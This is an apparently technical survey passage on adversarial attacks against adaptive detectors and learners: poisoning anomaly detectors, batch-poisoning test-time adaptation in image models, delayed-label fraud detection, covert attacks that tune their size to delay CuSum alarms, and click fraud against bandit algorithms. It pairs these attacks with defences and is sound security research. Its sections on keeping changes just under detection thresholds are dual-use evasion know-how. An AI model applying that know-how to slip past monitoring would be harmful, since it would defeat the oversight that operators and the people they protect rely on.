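The factor 1.486 makes the result match the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. In the example of the link with 100 units of traffic, the intruder's bursts raise the median only to about 101.4 and this measure of spread to about 11.5. The alarm line moves from 130 to 136 rather than to 205. This protection depends on the bursts filling fewer than half of the intervals. If they filled more than half, the median would be one of the intruder's values.

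On the Abilene data, moderate amounts of chaff brought the PCA detector close to random guessing, while ANTIDOTE performed much better. Without poisoning, the two detectors had nearly the same error rates.

Some later work calculates how much poisoning a detector can withstand. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives bounds for detectors that measure how far each new observation lies from an average of earlier ones. It considers both attackers who control all the incoming data and attackers with limited control. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the smallest number of poisoned samples an attacker would need against three standard detection methods.

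Other research studies newer detectors, such as neural networks that monitor industrial plants and retrain on operating data. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues point out that it is hard to do much physical damage in a plant while staying within what such a network accepts as normal. An attacker who wants to do serious damage therefore has a reason to first change what the network accepts.

### Image models that recompute normal values

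An image classifier trained on clear photographs makes more mistakes in fog, or with a noisy camera. Test-time adaptation tries to correct this after deployment by adjusting the model to the images it is receiving, without being told what they show. The most common way is through batch normalisation, a step inside many image networks that puts each internal feature on a standard scale:

z = γ × (h − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

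Here h is the strength of a feature in one image (its activation), μ and σ² are the feature's mean and variance, γ and β are constants learned in training, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Normally μ and σ² are also fixed after training. With test-time adaptation, the model recomputes them from the current batch of images, often 200 at a time. If fog weakens a feature in every image, the mean falls too, so the normalised values stay roughly what they would be on a clear day. Some methods also adjust γ and β to make the model's predictions more confident.

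The result for each image now depends on the other images in the batch. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and variance 1 among 190 ordinary images, and an attacker adds ten images in which its value is 10. The mean of the batch rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to about 2.39. Leaving out γ, β and ε, an ordinary image with a value of 1.5 gets (1.5 − 0.5)/2.39 = 0.42, and one with a value of 0.3 gets −0.08. Many networks set negative values to zero at the next step, which removes the feature from the second image even though nobody has altered that image.

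One such shift might not matter, but a network has many of these layers, each with many features. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute images that together push a chosen picture towards a chosen wrong label.

In the simplest methods, each batch is a new context. The model learns from 200 images and discards what it learned when the next 200 arrive. An attacker can therefore exploit the early period in any batch, not only the first. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared an attack on a single batch, after earlier batches with no malicious images, with an attack on every batch from the first. On one dataset, the attacker made the model mislabel the chosen image 83.9% of the time in the first case and 84.0% in the second.

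### From 5% of a batch to half of it

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) were the first to study this weakness, in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. They used standard test sets of deliberately degraded photographs: CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which have small images in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet-C, which has larger images in 1,000 categories. In each trial they picked one image and a wrong label for it at random, then computed malicious images to go into the same batch.

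With 10 malicious images in a batch of 200, the attack succeeded in 93% to 99% of trials on ImageNet-C, depending on the adaptation method. On CIFAR-10-C it succeeded in only 23% to 26% of trials, and it took 40 malicious images to reach 83% to 93%. An attacker could also aim to raise the error rate on all the ordinary images in a batch. When 20 of 200 images were malicious, that rate rose from 48% to 79% on ImageNet-C with the simplest adaptation method.

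Wu and colleagues assumed a strong attacker, such as a malicious insider, who knows the model's current parameters and can see all the other images in the batch. In the main tests, there was also no limit on how the malicious images could look. When they had to be almost indistinguishable from ordinary ones, the attacker needed 32 of them, or 16% of the batch, to reach a success rate close to 100% on ImageNet-C.

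Later studies assumed that the attacker had less access and information. The most recent, *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, May 2026), assumes that the attacker has a copy of the original model, perhaps because it is public, but can't see other users' images and doesn't know which adaptation method the service uses. The attacker wants the model to mislabel only images that contain a certain trigger, such as a small patch or a faint wave pattern, and to leave everyone else's results mostly unchanged. Earlier attacks were less specific and tended to push many similar images towards the same label, which an operator could notice even without knowing the correct labels.

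On CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time when the attacker supplied half of every batch, compared with about 3% for the same trigger without an attack. The average success rate fell to about 60% when the attacker's share varied at random between 10% and 50%, and to about 38% when the share in most batches was near 10%. Nguyen and Nguyen acknowledge that the attack weakens as the share becomes very small.

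The two studies can't be compared directly because the attackers differ in both their goals and their knowledge. Still, an outsider seems to need a much larger part of the batch than an insider. Supplying half of the images would be hard in a busy service with many users, but easier in a small one. All of these are laboratory results on standard datasets, and none shows that anyone has attacked a working system this way. Researchers are also starting to study other settings. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes an attack on federated systems, in which many devices each adapt a model to their own data.

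### Comparing the defences

Several adaptation methods already ignore images on which the model is very uncertain, to avoid learning from noise, but malicious images often get through this filter because they tend to produce confident predictions. When Park and colleagues tested batches in which 20% of the images were malicious, at least 15% of the images left after filtering were malicious.

The paper's own method, MedBN, replaces the mean in batch normalisation with the median. A single extreme value can move a mean as far as the attacker likes, but the median stays within the range of the ordinary values as long as fewer than half of the values are malicious. MedBN still calculates the variance as a mean, using squared distances from the median. In the example with ten malicious images, the median is about 0.07, so the image with a value of 0.3 is normalised to about 0.10 instead of −0.08.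 Its feature survives but is still much weaker than it should be, because the malicious images still inflate the variance.

Park and colleagues also tried using medians to measure spread, as ANTIDOTE does. This gave strong protection but reduced accuracy substantially, so they left it out. The same change barely reduced the Abilene detector's performance, possibly because that detector learned its patterns with the new measure from the start, whereas an image network has already been trained on features scaled by ordinary variances.

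A different approach is to give less weight to the current batch. Wu and colleagues mixed its statistics with those from training, which an attacker at test time can't touch:

μ = τ × μ(training) + (1 − τ) × μ(batch)

They did the same for the variance. With τ = 0 the model uses only the batch statistics, and with τ = 1 it uses only the training statistics, so it doesn't adapt. The training statistics act as a prior. For the mean, setting τ to 0.6 with a batch of 200 images is like adding 300 imaginary images with the average values from training.

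A moving average is similar but changes with each batch. It starts from the training statistics and moves part of the way towards those of each new batch. Park and colleagues tested all of these against an attacker who knew the model, the other images and the defence. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded when 40 of 200 images were malicious for the two CIFAR datasets, and 20 of 200 for ImageNet-C.

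| Source of the normal values | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the current batch | 83.9 | 91.8 | 97.8 |
| Batch mixed with training statistics | 33.9 | 16.6 | 32.2 |
| Moving average, 80% weight on the past | 18.2 | 8.7 | 11.0 |
| Median of the current batch | 19.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Median with moving average | 8.7 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

(The version of mixing in the table also follows a suggestion by Wu and colleagues to leave the last few normalisation layers out of the adaptation.)

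The median did best overall, and it reduced accuracy only slightly on the easier datasets. Without any attack, it raised the error rate from 14.9% to 15.2% on CIFAR-10-C and from 40.1% to 40.8% on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, the error rate rose from 66.6% to 69.6%. Because the model had been right only a third of the time, it lost about one in eleven of its correct answers. In a test on street scenes with only three images per batch, one of them malicious, the median cut the attack success rate from 69% to zero, again with a slight loss of accuracy.

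In Wu and colleagues' own tests of mixing on ImageNet-C, accuracy held up until τ passed 0.6 and then fell. Leaving the last layers on their training statistics lowered accuracy by about another two percentage points. With both measures in place, attacks using 20 malicious images still succeeded about half the time against a standard model, compared with every time without a defence. Starting from a model trained to resist manipulated images helped further, but when such a model relied on batch statistics alone, 32 malicious images could still defeat it more than 70% of the time.

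A moving average makes the model adapt more slowly, which error rates on a long series of images can hide. If each update keeps 80% of the weight on past statistics, the training statistics still have about a third of the total weight after five batches and a tenth after ten. If the weather changes suddenly, the model makes more mistakes during those batches. The defence makes the early window longer but harder to exploit.

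The median's protection is also limited. Nguyen and Nguyen's attack still succeeded against MedBN 72% to 84% of the time on CIFAR-10-C. They say this is because malicious images computed against ordinary batch normalisation also shift the median. The attacker's share of the batch probably matters at least as much. Half of each batch was malicious in that test, and the median's guarantee only holds below half. Even then, it limits the shift but doesn't ensure that the shift is harmless. In Park and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C, attacks on MedBN succeeded 7% of the time with 10 malicious images out of 200, and 38% of the time with 80.

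Defences can also look better than they are if the attacker in the test doesn't respond to them. Nguyen and Nguyen tested a method that averages the model's parameters over time, instead of its normalisation statistics. It cut the success rate of their attack to about 13%. A simple change to the malicious images, which didn't require tailoring them to the defence, raised the rate back to about 41%.

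A more thorough solution is to stop one user's images from affecting another's results. Methods that adapt to each image separately prevent this kind of attack, but Wu and colleagues note that they usually perform worse than methods that use a batch. A service could also batch each customer's images separately. An outside attacker then couldn't add images to a customer's batch, but the model would have very little to adapt to if the customer sent only a few images.

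## Payment fraud and labels that arrive late

Most fraud detectors need labels to adapt, unlike intrusion detectors and image models, which can adapt to unlabeled data. A label records whether a past payment was fraudulent, and it often arrives days or weeks after the detector's decision on that payment. During this label delay, fraudsters can use a new method on many cards before the model has a confirmed example of it.

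### From payment to label

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues) describes a typical card-fraud system in which the terminal first checks the card's PIN, balance and status. Simple rules then refuse clearly fraudulent payments. These rules ignore the card's history because the system must respond almost at once. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) puts the time limit for this stage at about a tenth of a second. It adds that this stage is lenient, to avoid blocking honest customers, so a large share of frauds gets through.

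The system then runs a slower analysis, comparing the payment with earlier ones on the same card, for example by amount, frequency and location. Hand-written rules and a trained model each score the payment. One rule might give 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after the card was used on another continent. The payments with the highest scores become alerts, and investigators have time for only a few a day. They phone the cardholders, label the payments as fraudulent or genuine, and block any card that a thief has used.

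Labels for other payments take longer. Some cardholders dispute payments they didn't make, but they may not read their statements for weeks, and the dispute involves paperwork. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, such as a month, the system counts it as genuine. A fraud the cardholder overlooks therefore enters the training data as a genuine payment.

The model usually retrains once a day, so retraining adds little to the delay. Putting a new model into service can add much more, because banks have to test and approve it first, as Solozobov (2026) notes in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*. With testing and approval included, it can take six months or more to confirm a suspected problem.

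### The time it takes to block a card

Nguyen and colleagues measured part of this delay in a real payment system. An hour after the first fraud on a card, investigators had blocked only 1% of the compromised cards. After a day they had blocked 30%, and blocking most of them took a week to ten days.

The cards stayed in use in the meantime. Within a day of the first fraud, more than 90% of them had at least one further payment, about 78% had two or more, 70% had three or more and 66% had four or more. Many of these payments followed almost immediately, which fits fraud experts' view that thieves use a stolen card as much as they can in a short time. But the counts include the cardholders' own payments, so they don't show how many further frauds there were on each card.

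After a day, 70% of the cards were still unblocked and 70% had three further payments, so both were true of at least 40%. On those cards, the system had plenty of new information before anyone had confirmed the first fraud.

Label delay can matter more than how much data a system needs. In the earlier example, where half of a merchant's payments were fraudulent, a system with a Beta(1, 19) prior cut the merchant off after 16 payments, but only because it learned immediately which ones were fraudulent. If the merchant takes ten payments a day and every label arrives 30 days late, the cut-off comes after 316 payments, 158 of them fraudulent. With the much stronger Beta(10, 190) prior, the same delay moves the cut-off from 160 payments to 460.

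### Learning from investigated alerts

Investigators provide the quickest labels, but they mostly check payments that the model has already flagged as suspicious. About 0.2% of the payments in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' data were fraudulent. If investigators check 100 payments and find 40 frauds, fraud is 200 times as common among the payments they label as among all payments. A model that trains only on these labels learns to distinguish frauds from honest payments that look suspicious. It may do badly on ordinary payments, which are nearly all of the payments it processes.

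This bias probably helps fraudsters who try something new. If a new kind of fraud gets a low score, it raises no alert and gets no quick label, so the next day's model isn't trained to score it higher. It stays unlabelled until a cardholder complains. Investigators limit the problem somewhat, because when they check a card they label all its recent payments, including those with low scores.

The standard correction is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble payments in general. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that this didn't work on investigators' labels. They trained two models instead, one on the investigators' recent labels and one on the delayed labels for all payments, and averaged the results:

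fraud score = ½ × (score from recent labels) + ½ × (score from delayed labels)

If a single model trained on everything, the delayed labels would outweigh the recent ones, which are far fewer. In an earlier paper, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) trained separate models on the delayed and recent labels in two real datasets, and found that this could substantially raise the share of alerts that were real frauds. They attribute the improvement to a quicker response to changes in fraud. Further tests, in which they introduced changes on particular days, supported that explanation.

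Averaging can still slow the response to a completely new fraud method. Suppose the model trained on recent labels scores a payment 0.95 and the other model scores it 0.10. The average is 0.525, which is probably too low to trigger an alert, because there are so many payments each day that the ones that become alerts usually have averages close to 1.

Investigators could also check some payments just to learn from them. Tax and colleagues suggest occasionally investigating cases where the model is very uncertain. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since each such check takes time away from a payment that is more likely to be fraudulent. The lost time matters, but without some such checks, a system may never get labels for an important group of payments.

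### Payments that the model rejects

When a system blocks a payment, no money moves, so the cardholder has nothing to dispute. The system may never receive a label showing whether the block was correct. These missing labels also distort measurements of how well the system works.

Suppose a model blocks 90 of 100 frauds and lets ten through. Cardholders report all ten. The company audits 10% of the blocked payments, which confirms nine of the 90 frauds. The labelled data contain nine frauds that the model caught and ten that it missed, so its recall appears to be 9/19, or 47%, when it is really 90%. Without the audit, measured recall would be zero however good the model was.

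*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) simulated this situation with a public dataset of 284,807 real card payments. Every approved payment eventually got a label, but only 10% of rejected ones did. Over 15 runs, measured recall was about 43 percentage points too low on average. The share of honest payments that the model approved appeared 22 points too high, because most of the honest payments it rejected never got labels. The model was crude and rejected about a quarter of all payments, fewer than 1% of which were fraudulent. A system that rejected few honest payments would have a much smaller error in the measured approval rate, but not in recall.

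One correction is to count each audited rejection ten times, since the audit covers one in ten. In the example above, this turns the nine confirmed frauds back into 90. This correction brought Prati and de Faria's estimate of recall to within half a point of the true value, but it requires the exact audit rate and a reasonable number of frauds. When they gave most of the weight to the latest thousand or so payments, the estimate rested on fewer than two frauds at a time and was 29 points too low on average. An operator who wants to know how well the model is doing now, rather than over its whole history, would have this problem.

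They also tried filling in the missing labels with the model's own fraud probabilities, adjusted to match the labels that had arrived. Estimated recall was one point too low when labels came immediately, but 14 points too low when they came late. Without any audit, a company couldn't check whether such estimates were right for rejected payments.

### What monitoring the inputs can miss

While they wait for labels, companies often monitor the inputs to see whether payments are changing. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). It sorts the values of a feature, such as the payment amount, into bins and compares the share of payments in each bin with its past share:

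PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Solozobov reports that companies typically treat a population stability index (PSI) above 0.2 as a significant shift. Fraud is so rare that it could change completely without bringing the PSI near 0.2. Suppose ten bins each hold 10% of payments, and the 0.2% of payments that are fraudulent all move from the first bin to the second. The two bins' shares become 9.8% and 10.2%, and the PSI is about 0.00008.

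A more sensitive measure might catch that change, but some changes can't be detected from the inputs at all. Let P(X) be the distribution of the inputs and P(Y|X) the probability that a payment with given inputs is fraudulent. If thieves take over existing accounts and copy the owners' usual purchases, P(Y|X) rises while P(X) stays the same. Anything a monitor calculates from the inputs alone, including the model's scores, has a distribution that depends only on P(X), so the monitor will raise an alarm no more often than it would without the fraud.

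Solozobov illustrated this with a simulation on 590,540 real online payments from a period of six months. After training a simple model on the first 30 days, Solozobov monitored the inputs, the model's scores and its uncertainty over the next five 30-day periods. The changes in the data were artificial:

| Artificial change | Periods in which the monitors detected it |
|---|---|
| Random noise in three features | 5 of 5 |
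| Noise in the features and altered labels | 5 of 5 |
| Frauds relabelled as legitimate, features unchanged | 0 of 5 |

In the last of these tests, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.008 in the final period, compared with 0.142 without any change. The monitors had to give the same readings in both cases because they received the same inputs. The result therefore demonstrates the monitors' limit but doesn't show how often real fraud changes in this way. The test also removed frauds from the labels, whereas a real attack would add new ones.

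Solozobov separately simulated delays of 30 to 180 days and rated, from 0 to 1, how well the available evidence could support a judgement about the model. The rating depends on how many decisions have labels, how old the newest labels are, how well the model does on them, and how much the inputs have changed. With no change in fraud, it fell from 0.51 after 30 days to 0.04 after 180. With a change like the one in the relabelling test, it fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Solozobov chose in advance how fast the evidence would lose value, so these figures are weak evidence of how fast it does so in a real bank.

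Other signals, such as customer complaints or the first few disputes from a new batch of payments, are closer to the outcome. They might reveal a change that does not show in the inputs, but Solozobov proposes them without testing them. The paper's more dependable remedy is to determine the true labels for some recent payments at regular intervals.

### Drift detectors with late labels

A drift detector that uses labels can detect changes that input monitoring misses. ADWIN, a widely used example, keeps a window of recent results and splits it at different points. If the average error before and after one of these points differs enough, ADWIN discards the older results, and the model retrains on what remains.

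Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning (In) Security*, tested ADWIN on a stream of Android apps, some of which were malware. They used a random forest, a collection of decision trees, which updated itself as labels arrived. ADWIN improved detection considerably when labels were immediate. When labels came only one day late, the forest did much worse both with and without ADWIN. The version with ADWIN did worse of the two, and its precision fell by about half.

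Ceschin and colleagues explain that by the time the drift detector registers a change, the model is already learning from outdated data. The model replaces its older data with a smaller set of newer examples, but even those are out of date because their labels arrive late. In effect, the detector starts a new period of adjustment without giving the model the recent data it needs to adjust, so the model misses more of the new malware.

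The experiment tested one detector, and others may cope better. But one day is a short delay for malware. Ceschin and colleagues cite a study in which antivirus programs took about 19 days to detect most new threats. Card-fraud labels also usually take longer than a day, so a detector that performs well in a test with immediate labels could easily do harm in a payment system. Attackers who change their methods gradually can make the delay even longer.

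### Getting useful information sooner

Companies can get more labels from the same number of investigators by grouping related cases. For example, if several suspicious payments come from one internet address, an investigator can examine them together. Tax and colleagues note that this provides better evidence and lets a company act on more payments in the same time. Companies can also ask customers to confirm payments, which can produce an answer within minutes.

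Nguyen and colleagues instead used the payments made on a card between its first fraud and an investigator's review. A payment in a foreign country may look suspicious by itself, but less so if the next few come from the same area, as they would on a trip. Frauds often come in series, so later payments can also strengthen a suspicion.

They compared two kinds of neural network on data from 30 million card payments. One read only the current payment and earlier ones on the same card. The other also read later payments, working backwards from the latest. Each network read five payments in total. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect model and close to zero for random guessing when frauds are this rare. The last column shows how well the network identified compromised cards from their first fraud alone.

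| Payments read besides the current one | All frauds | First fraud on each card |
|---|---|---|
| 4 earlier | 0.336 | 0.137 |
| 3 earlier, 1 later | 0.349 | 0.182 |
| 2 earlier, 2 later | 0.381 | 0.218 |
| 1 earlier, 3 later | 0.370 | 0.205 |

Adding two later payments raised the score for first frauds by more than half, and adding just one produced much of that gain. In another test, a network that already had four earlier payments improved more when given two later payments than when given two more earlier ones.

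The network has to wait for those payments, so it can't replace the check at the moment of purchase. The wait is usually short compared with a week, since about 78% of compromised cards had two more payments within a day, but some of those payments may be further frauds that have already gone through. Nguyen and colleagues measured how well the network ranked payments and cards. A better ranking should help investigators reach compromised cards earlier, but the study didn't test how much sooner they would have blocked them.

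The tests included only cards with at least five payments, so they don't show whether the method would work on a new card. The method also does nothing to stop a thief who makes one large purchase and throws the card away.

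## Small changes chosen to delay detection

A detector that gets its data without delay still needs time to notice an attack, because one odd measurement may be chance. An attacker can lengthen this early window by making smaller changes. A smaller attack does less harm per day but lasts longer, so the attacker must choose how large a change to make. Statisticians have worked on the detector's side of this problem for about a century. Recent papers on "covert adversaries" calculate the attacker's best choice.

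### How CuSum accumulates evidence

CuSum, short for cumulative sum, is a detection procedure that Page proposed in 1954, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, recount. It needs a description of normal data, which stays fixed here (unlike in the Boiling Frog attack, where the attacker gradually shifted it), and a description of the data after a change. For each observation x, it calculates how strongly x favours the second description over the first:

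evidence = ln(probability density of x after the change / probability density of x normally)

It adds this to a running total W, but never lets the total fall below zero:

new W = max(0, old W + evidence)

The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. On average, the evidence is negative before a change and positive after it, so W stays near zero until the change and then climbs. Without the floor at zero, W would become very negative during a long quiet period, and the detector would not detect an attack until new evidence had cancelled out the negative total.

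Take the earlier example of a link whose traffic averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 10, and suppose the detector is looking for a rise to 110. If the traffic follows a bell curve, the evidence from a reading x is (x − 105)/10. With h = 3, six readings might go like this:

| Reading | Evidence | W |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 89 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 108 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 119 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
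| 104 | −0.1 | 1.6 |
| 121 | 1.6 | 3.2 (alarm) |

None of these readings comes near 130, the alarm threshold in the earlier example. A rule that compares only the latest reading with 130 raises a false alarm about once in 740 readings and takes 44 readings on average to detect a rise to 110. CuSum takes about 10 readings when h is set to give the same false alarm rate.

### Lorden's formula for the delay

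A lower threshold h detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) simulated data whose average rose by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With h = 2, CuSum raised the alarm 60 observations later. With h = 1, it would have detected the change sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

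Two numbers describe this compromise. G is the average time until a false alarm when nothing changes. The detection delay is the average time from a change to the alarm, in the worst case for the detector. For CuSum, the worst case is a change when W is at zero, because any higher value is already closer to the alarm threshold.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, worked out how the two are related. If the change has a fixed size and G is large, then

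delay ≈ ln G / D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the changed data from the normal data, the average evidence each observation supplies after the change. If the two kinds of data look nearly the same, D is close to zero. The formula makes sense because a threshold of about ln G is enough to keep false alarms as rare as required, and W rises towards that threshold by about D per observation. Lorden also proved that no other detector with the same G can do substantially better when G is large.

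When a bell curve shifts by m standard deviations, D is m²/2. For a shift of one standard deviation and G = 10,000, Lorden's formula gives a delay of 9.2/0.5, or about 18 observations. Raising G to 100 million only doubles the delay. An operator can therefore make false alarms very rare without adding much delay when the size of the change is fixed.

### When the attacker chooses the size

Lorden's formula assumes that the change stays the same size however large G is. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, consider an attacker who knows G and chooses m accordingly. They model the data as Brownian motion, the continuous version of a running total of random readings, to which the attacker adds a steady drift of m. With one unit of time per reading, this is like raising every reading by m standard deviations. CuSum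 then has exact formulas:

G = (2/m²)(e^h − h − 1)

delay = (2/m²)(e^(−h) + h − 1)

Given G and m, the first formula determines h, and the second then gives the delay. (For the settings in Xie and colleagues' simulation, m = 0.1 and h = 2, the average delay is about 227 observations, so their run was a lucky one.) Ramtin and colleagues define damage as m times the delay, the total that the attacker adds before the alarm. For G = 10,000:

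| m | Threshold h | Delay | Damage | Delay by Lorden's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 15 | 15.0 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 605 | 60.5 | 1,840 |
| 0.03 | 2.0 | 2,560 | 76.7 | 20,500 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 5,640 | 56.4 | 184,000 |

A moderately small change does the most damage. With readings every five minutes, as on the Abilene network, G = 10,000 means a false alarm about every 35 days. An attacker who adds a full standard deviation has 75 minutes before the alarm. One who adds 0.03 standard deviations has about nine days and does five times as much damage.

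Lorden's formula fails badly for the smaller changes. It implies that an attacker could do unlimited damage by making m ever smaller, but the real delay can't exceed G, because by then the detector will on average have raised an alarm by chance. When m is tiny, the delay is close to G, so the damage is about m × G and rises with m. The damage falls once m is large enough for the delay to shrink almost as fast as 1/m². It peaks when m is of the order of 1/√G, where the shift adds up to about √G over G readings, roughly the same as the random variation in their total.

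Ramtin and colleagues prove that the damage is greatest when m is of order 1/√G, and that the maximum damage is of order √G. Solving their formulas numerically gives a peak at m ≈ 3.3/√G, with damage of about 0.77√G. For G = 10,000, the peak is at m ≈ 0.033, with damage of about 77.

Raising G reduces false alarms but increases the damage an attacker can do, which grows with the square root of G. If an operator tired of false alarms (which an attacker may have provoked) raises G from 10,000 to a million, the damage from a shift of one standard deviation rises from 15 to 24, but the damage from the attacker's best choice rises from 77 to 768.

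### Separate observations and other kinds of change

Most detectors receive separate observations, so W moves in jumps and usually overshoots the threshold h. The formulas for Brownian motion are then only approximate. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) shows that this overshoot shrinks to zero as the change gets smaller, under conditions that it verifies for normal distributions and for exponential distributions, a common model of waiting times. In that limit the formulas are exact, with D in place of m²/2.

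The result also applies when an attacker makes readings more variable instead of raising their average. The most damaging increase in variance is again of order 1/√G. For exponentially distributed waiting times, such as the gaps between requests to a server, the most damaging change in the average gap, as a proportion of the normal gap, is also of order 1/√G.

### If the detector doesn't know the size

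These results give the detector a large advantage, because CuSum needs m to calculate the evidence and a real attacker wouldn't reveal it. Suppose the operator has set CuSum to look for a shift of one standard deviation, with G = 10,000, and the attacker adds only 0.1 standard deviations. On the link in the example, average traffic rises to 101, but only readings above 105 count as evidence of an attack, so W still tends to fall. By the standard formula for Brownian motion with drift, the delay is about 2,820 readings instead of 605. The attacker does the most damage against this detector by adding about 0.08. The damage is then about 289, nearly four times the peak of 77 against a detector set to the true m.

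The operator can avoid this by tuning CuSum to detect the most damaging change, m = 0.033. In the Brownian model, no steady shift can then do more than about 77 in damage. But CuSum would detect large attacks more slowly, so a shift of one standard deviation would go undetected for about 66 readings instead of 15.

Another option is the generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test, which tries every possible starting time and size of change and uses the combination that fits the data best. *Quickest Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams Using the James-Stein Estimator* (2024) notes that, for a change of any fixed size, the test's delay matches CuSum's to a first approximation when G is large. Like Lorden's formula, this guarantee doesn't cover a covert attacker, whose change shrinks as G grows. The GLR test also has to keep rechecking old observations, so operators often restrict it to a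 window of recent ones, according to Xie and colleagues. A window of 500 readings would contain very little evidence of a shift of 0.033.

The detector also needs an estimate of normal behavior, which is hardest to get soon after deployment. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) extends CuSum-type tests to cases where neither the normal nor the changed distribution is known, but these tests must still estimate the normal average from data. An average of 21 daily readings, the longest training period for the Sentinel rules described earlier, has a standard error of about 0.22 standard deviations. That is more than six times the most damaging shift for G = 10,000, and a detector would need over 900 readings to reduce the standard error to the size of that shift. An attacker who starts early can therefore hide a much larger change, because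 the estimate of normal behavior is still uncertain.

### If the attacker doesn't know G

An outsider may be unable to find out how an operator has set the threshold. This probably matters less than it seems, because the damage changes slowly with m near its peak. If G is 10,000 and the attacker believes it is 1,000 or 100,000, the m they choose still does about three-quarters of the maximum damage, again assuming a detector that knows m. Ramtin and colleagues also cite earlier work on attackers who don't know G and can vary the change over time.

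A stronger assumption is that the alarm ends the attack permanently. If the attacker could return immediately with a new account, many short attacks with a large m would do far more damage in the same time than one long attack with a small m. These results are mathematical and don't show that real attackers choose their changes this way.

### If harm needs a large act

Measuring damage as m times the delay fits attacks such as skimming money or slowly copying data, where taking twice as much per day does twice the harm. Other harms grow faster than m. If harm per reading grows with m², the total harm in the table's four cases for G = 10,000 is 15, 6.1, 2.3 and 0.56, and the largest change does the most harm. The general result in the 2026 paper by Ramtin and colleagues accordingly covers only harm that grows in proportion to a power of D below 1, which for a shifted average means more slowly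 than m².

In some settings, the attacker chooses a distribution rather than a single number. *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* (2025) covers games in which players follow recommended moves, as when drivers follow suggested routes. It derives a family of distributions that give an attacker the best trade-off between impact and the risk of detection.

If a change does no harm below a certain size, an attacker gains nothing by making it smaller than that. For example, a flood might overload a link only when it adds at least one standard deviation to the traffic. Against a CuSum detector tuned to detect it, that flood does damage of at most 15, instead of 77.

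An attacker who does all the harm in a single act doesn't benefit from the time CuSum takes to accumulate evidence, but CuSum is also the wrong tool for detecting that act. A single reading five standard deviations above average adds only 4.5 to W when the detector is set to detect a shift of one, and the threshold for G = 10,000 is 8.5. A Shewhart chart, which tests each observation separately, does better. Xie and colleagues report that, for a given rate of false alarms, it has the highest possible probability of detecting a change at the moment it occurs. With G = 10,000, its alarm line would be about 3.7 standard deviations above average, and an act that raised the reading by five standard deviations would cross it about 90% of the time.

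An attacker may still be able to disguise a large act. *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of Transient Adversarial Attacks* (2022) analyses the Shewhart rule against an adversary who uses resources to change how the abnormal measurements look. Even an immediate alarm helps only if the system can stop the act before it takes effect, as a bank can by holding a large transfer until someone has checked it.

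## Corrupting the first observations of a learning algorithm

A bandit algorithm only receives results for the options it chooses, unlike an intrusion detector, which receives the same traffic regardless of its earlier outputs. An early mistake can therefore stop the bandit algorithm from collecting the data that would correct it, so a short attack at the start can do harm long after it ends.

### Choosing which advertisement to show

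The usual example is a website that shows one ad per page view and is designed to get as many clicks as possible. The ads' click rates are unknown, and the site can learn about an ad only by showing it. Each time it shows a poor ad, it may lose a click that a better one would have won.

One solution, active arm elimination ("arm" is the field's word for an option), shows the ads in rotation. It puts a confidence interval around each ad's observed click rate, a range that almost certainly contains the true rate. After n showings, and leaving out constants, the interval extends in each direction by

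width = √(ln T / n)

where T is the total number of rounds. When two intervals no longer overlap, the algorithm drops the ad with the lower one and never shows it again. Suppose that two ads have click rates of 0.8 and 0.5, and that T is a million. The intervals separate after about 614 showings of each ad. By then the worse ad has cost the site about 184 clicks, and it costs nothing more after that.

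The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm uses similar intervals but never drops an ad. It always shows the ad whose interval has the highest upper end, so an ad with few showings and a wide interval gets another chance.

Thompson sampling keeps a Beta distribution for each ad's click rate, starting from Beta(1, 1) and adding clicks to the first number and non-clicks to the second. In each round it draws a random value from every ad's distribution and shows the ad with the highest draw.

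### Eliminating the best option

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, pointed out that an attacker can make the active arm elimination algorithm drop the best option by corrupting only the first O(log T) of T rounds. One of their examples is click fraud, in which bots run searches that trigger an ad but don't click on it, so the ad looks unpopular and the algorithm favours a competitor's.

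In the two-ad example, suppose the attacker suppresses every click on the better ad from the start. The observed rates are 0 and about 0.5, and the intervals separate after about 222 showings of each ad, when the attacker has suppressed about 180 clicks. The algorithm then drops the better ad for good, and the site loses 0.3 clicks per round for the rest of the million rounds, or about 300,000 clicks. If T were a billion, the attacker would have to suppress about 270 clicks, and the site would lose about 300 million.

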